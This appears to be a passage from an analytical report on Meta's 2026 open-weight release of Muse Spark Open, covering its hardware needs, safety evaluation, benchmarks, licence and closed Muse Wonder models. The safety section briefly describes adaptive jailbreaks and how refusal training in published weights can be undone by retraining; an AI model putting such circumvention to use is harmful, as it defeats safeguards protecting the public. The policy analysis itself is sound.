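Meta also showed the model running on two linked Apple Mac Studio computers. Each can have 512 gigabytes of memory, so the pair can hold all the weights at one byte each, with about 200 gigabytes to spare. This is practical because the model uses only 42 billion weights for each token, so the computers have to read about 42 gigabytes per token. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so if the two take turns, they can produce at most about 28 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The two computers are expensive, but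 a small company or a university department could afford them.

### The safety case for publishing it

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training because downloaded copies run without the company's filters. The training was meant to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model", according to the model card quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Meta still recommended that developers add their own guardrails.

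The open model came out after Muse Spark 1.3 and performed less well, so some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged it. Lambert thought the model was much more likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2, in which case the training had lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's combined index by only one point. Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) also gave version 1.2 as the starting point.

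If the drop was that small, the extra training did little harm to the model, and it should help against people who simply ask for something dangerous. It may help less against determined users. In its report on the original Muse Spark, Meta had found the model susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps changing a request until the model complies, and someone who has the weights can make unlimited attempts in private.

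Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It put the detailed results in the model card. The framework's name was new. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* had still used the name Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta gave version 2 in April.

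Version 2 required Meta to retrain a model in dangerous subjects and test it before opening the weights. If the new framework keeps this rule, meeting the thresholds should mean that even a maliciously retrained version of Muse Spark Open would not be too dangerous. If Meta relaxed the rule, meeting them could mean only that the model usually refuses dangerous requests. In the announcement, Meta described the safeguards but did not report the results of any such retraining.

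That result matters because Wang had said in the spring that Meta could not safely contain Muse Spark's biological risks in an open release, yet five months later Meta opened an improved version of it. Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the later version, found in further tests that the original concern was exaggerated, or decided that stronger open models from China had made the extra risk small. Each would be a different safety case, and Meta did not say in the announcement which one applied. Additional refusal training would be the least convincing answer, because it is the easiest protection to undo.

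Meta also released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". The report on Muse Spark 1.1 covered the model's performance and its results in each area of catastrophic risk, so the report on Muse Spark Open could settle much of this. But if outside experts find a serious flaw when they read it, people will already have copies of the weights.

### Behind the best Chinese models

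Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model, and Lambert agreed that it was the strongest by some distance. He placed it above the Chinese model GLM 5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, both of which had been available for about two months or more. Excluding Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, another new American model, he counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one. He estimated that Meta and Reflection had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

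Meta's own scores for the model, reported by Riley, were mixed. It scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, behind GLM 5.3, Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, which scored 85. On MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which of 220 software tools a task requires, it scored 89.2 and beat every rival Meta listed. It also scored about twice as high as two other American open models on JobBench, a test for agents.

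These results are an argument for releasing Muse Spark Open. Somebody looking for a free model to write malicious code could already download a better one, so the release probably adds little risk there. The argument is weaker for tasks that depend on using many tools in the right order, where Muse Spark Open led in Meta's comparison. It doesn't apply to biology, which none of these tests measures.

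People may still use Muse Spark even though it is second-best. Lambert has found that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and quality.

### A tighter licence than Llama's

Meta released Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License, with what it called "limited commercial terms". Many developers can use the model for free, but they must display a "Built with Muse" label and avoid a list of prohibited uses, including military applications and critical infrastructure. These conditions don't apply to Glimmer.

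Accounts of the revenue limit differ. Riley wrote that a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells the model as a hosted service and has taken in more than $20 million over 12 months. Lambert put the limit at $20 million per month and applied it to the total revenue of any company deploying the model. A hosting company with $50 million in annual revenue would need Meta's permission under Riley's account but not under Lambert's. A supermarket chain that used the model in an app could need permission under Lambert's account, but not under Riley's, because it does not sell the model as a service.

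Either limit affects many more companies than the one in the Llama licences, which required permission only from companies with over 700 million monthly users. Lambert explained that other developers of open models use revenue limits to get a share of what hosting companies earn. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he wanted a share when cloud companies resold Llama, and Meta now apparently wants a share from smaller hosts too.

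Lambert also reported that the conditions extend to the model's outputs, which makes it unclear whether developers can legally use its answers to train other models. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay, in which he wrote that people should be free to learn from "anything you can observe" and defended distillation as an important principle of open-source AI. Llama 3.1's licence had expressly allowed distillation. Lambert doubted that Meta would pursue any but the worst violations, though a cautious company might still choose a Chinese model with simpler terms.

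### Muse Wonder stays closed

On 12 October, three days before it opened Muse Spark, Meta launched two stronger models. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes them as Meta's most capable to date. Customers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code, while Muse Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers. Lambert judged that on traditional benchmarks they trailed only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and were similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

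Meta built both on larger base models than Muse Spark's and reported a benefit that ordinary benchmarks can miss. At several levels of reasoning effort, Meta compared each model's scores on the kinds of task it had concentrated on during post-training with the model's scores on other kinds. For a given score on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict. Meta attributed this to the larger base model. The new lab had started small to test its methods, and this result gave it a reason to build large models again.

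Meta does not appear to have given a specific reason for keeping Muse Wonder's weights private, but its product plans gave it an obvious commercial motive. The launch was mainly about products. Muse Wonder would soon power Meta's personal agent, starting with paying subscribers, and Meta planned to use it to develop specialised models for everyone else.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that developers copy one another's innovations within months, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was discussing competition between countries, but the same is true of companies. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August and its weights about two months later, once it had a better model to sell.

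The essay does not present a delay in publishing weights as a safety measure, though a safety argument would be possible. Zuckerberg had written that defenders would sometimes have more advanced models than attackers, and that governments might need a period of advantage when new capabilities emerge. Holding back the strongest model for a while would give both groups a lead, but Meta sells Muse Wonder to the public.

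Between August and October, Meta opened a small model immediately, opened its middle model after a delay, and kept the strongest one closed. Siegler had predicted roughly this in July 2025, and Zuckerberg's promise to open "some" models allows for it. But it is too early to call this a settled practice. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's best model when the company promised to open it, so in August Meta was apparently willing to publish the weights of its flagship. In September it would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin pointed out that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Meta therefore has less to gain in Europe from opening its strongest models than weaker ones.

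One round of releases doesn't show whether Meta's policy is to publish Muse Wonder's weights after releasing a successor or to keep them closed. The policy would be clearer if Meta published the weights at that point, or if it went through several generations without doing so.

### What these releases suggest about Behemoth

Muse Spark Open is the largest model whose weights Meta published in this period. Its release makes the size argument from July 2025 harder to accept as a reason Meta never released Behemoth.

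| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at one byte each | Released openly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 405 GB | Yes |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | Up to 2,000 GB | No |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 billion | 30 GB | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 816 GB | Yes |

Muse Spark Open has twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, so total size alone did not stop Meta from publishing a model. Other companies host it for people who can't run it themselves, as they did with Llama 3.1 405B.

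The comparison is limited because Behemoth was about two and a half times as large as Muse Spark Open and had nearly seven times as many active parameters. On the Mac Studios in Meta's demonstration, it would have needed at least four machines instead of two, and could have produced only about four tokens a second. Hosting companies would also have needed more hardware to run it, and would have had to charge much more for each answer. But Meta had not previously treated high running costs as a reason to keep a model private. It released Llama 3.1 405B, which uses even more parameters for each token than Behemoth did.

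The October release also weakens the idea that Meta's new leaders shelved Behemoth because they opposed open weights. Wang's division published Muse Spark Open, and Zuckerberg ran Meta throughout. They may have been more hostile to openness in 2025 and changed their minds as Chinese open models improved, but they evidently had no lasting objection to publishing a large model.

Meta also did not insist on having the best open model in the world, since it released Muse Spark Open knowing that several Chinese models were better at coding. But it did have a clear improvement to offer. The original Muse Spark had beaten Maverick, the best model Meta had previously opened, by almost 20 points on GPQA Diamond, while Behemoth had beaten Maverick by four.
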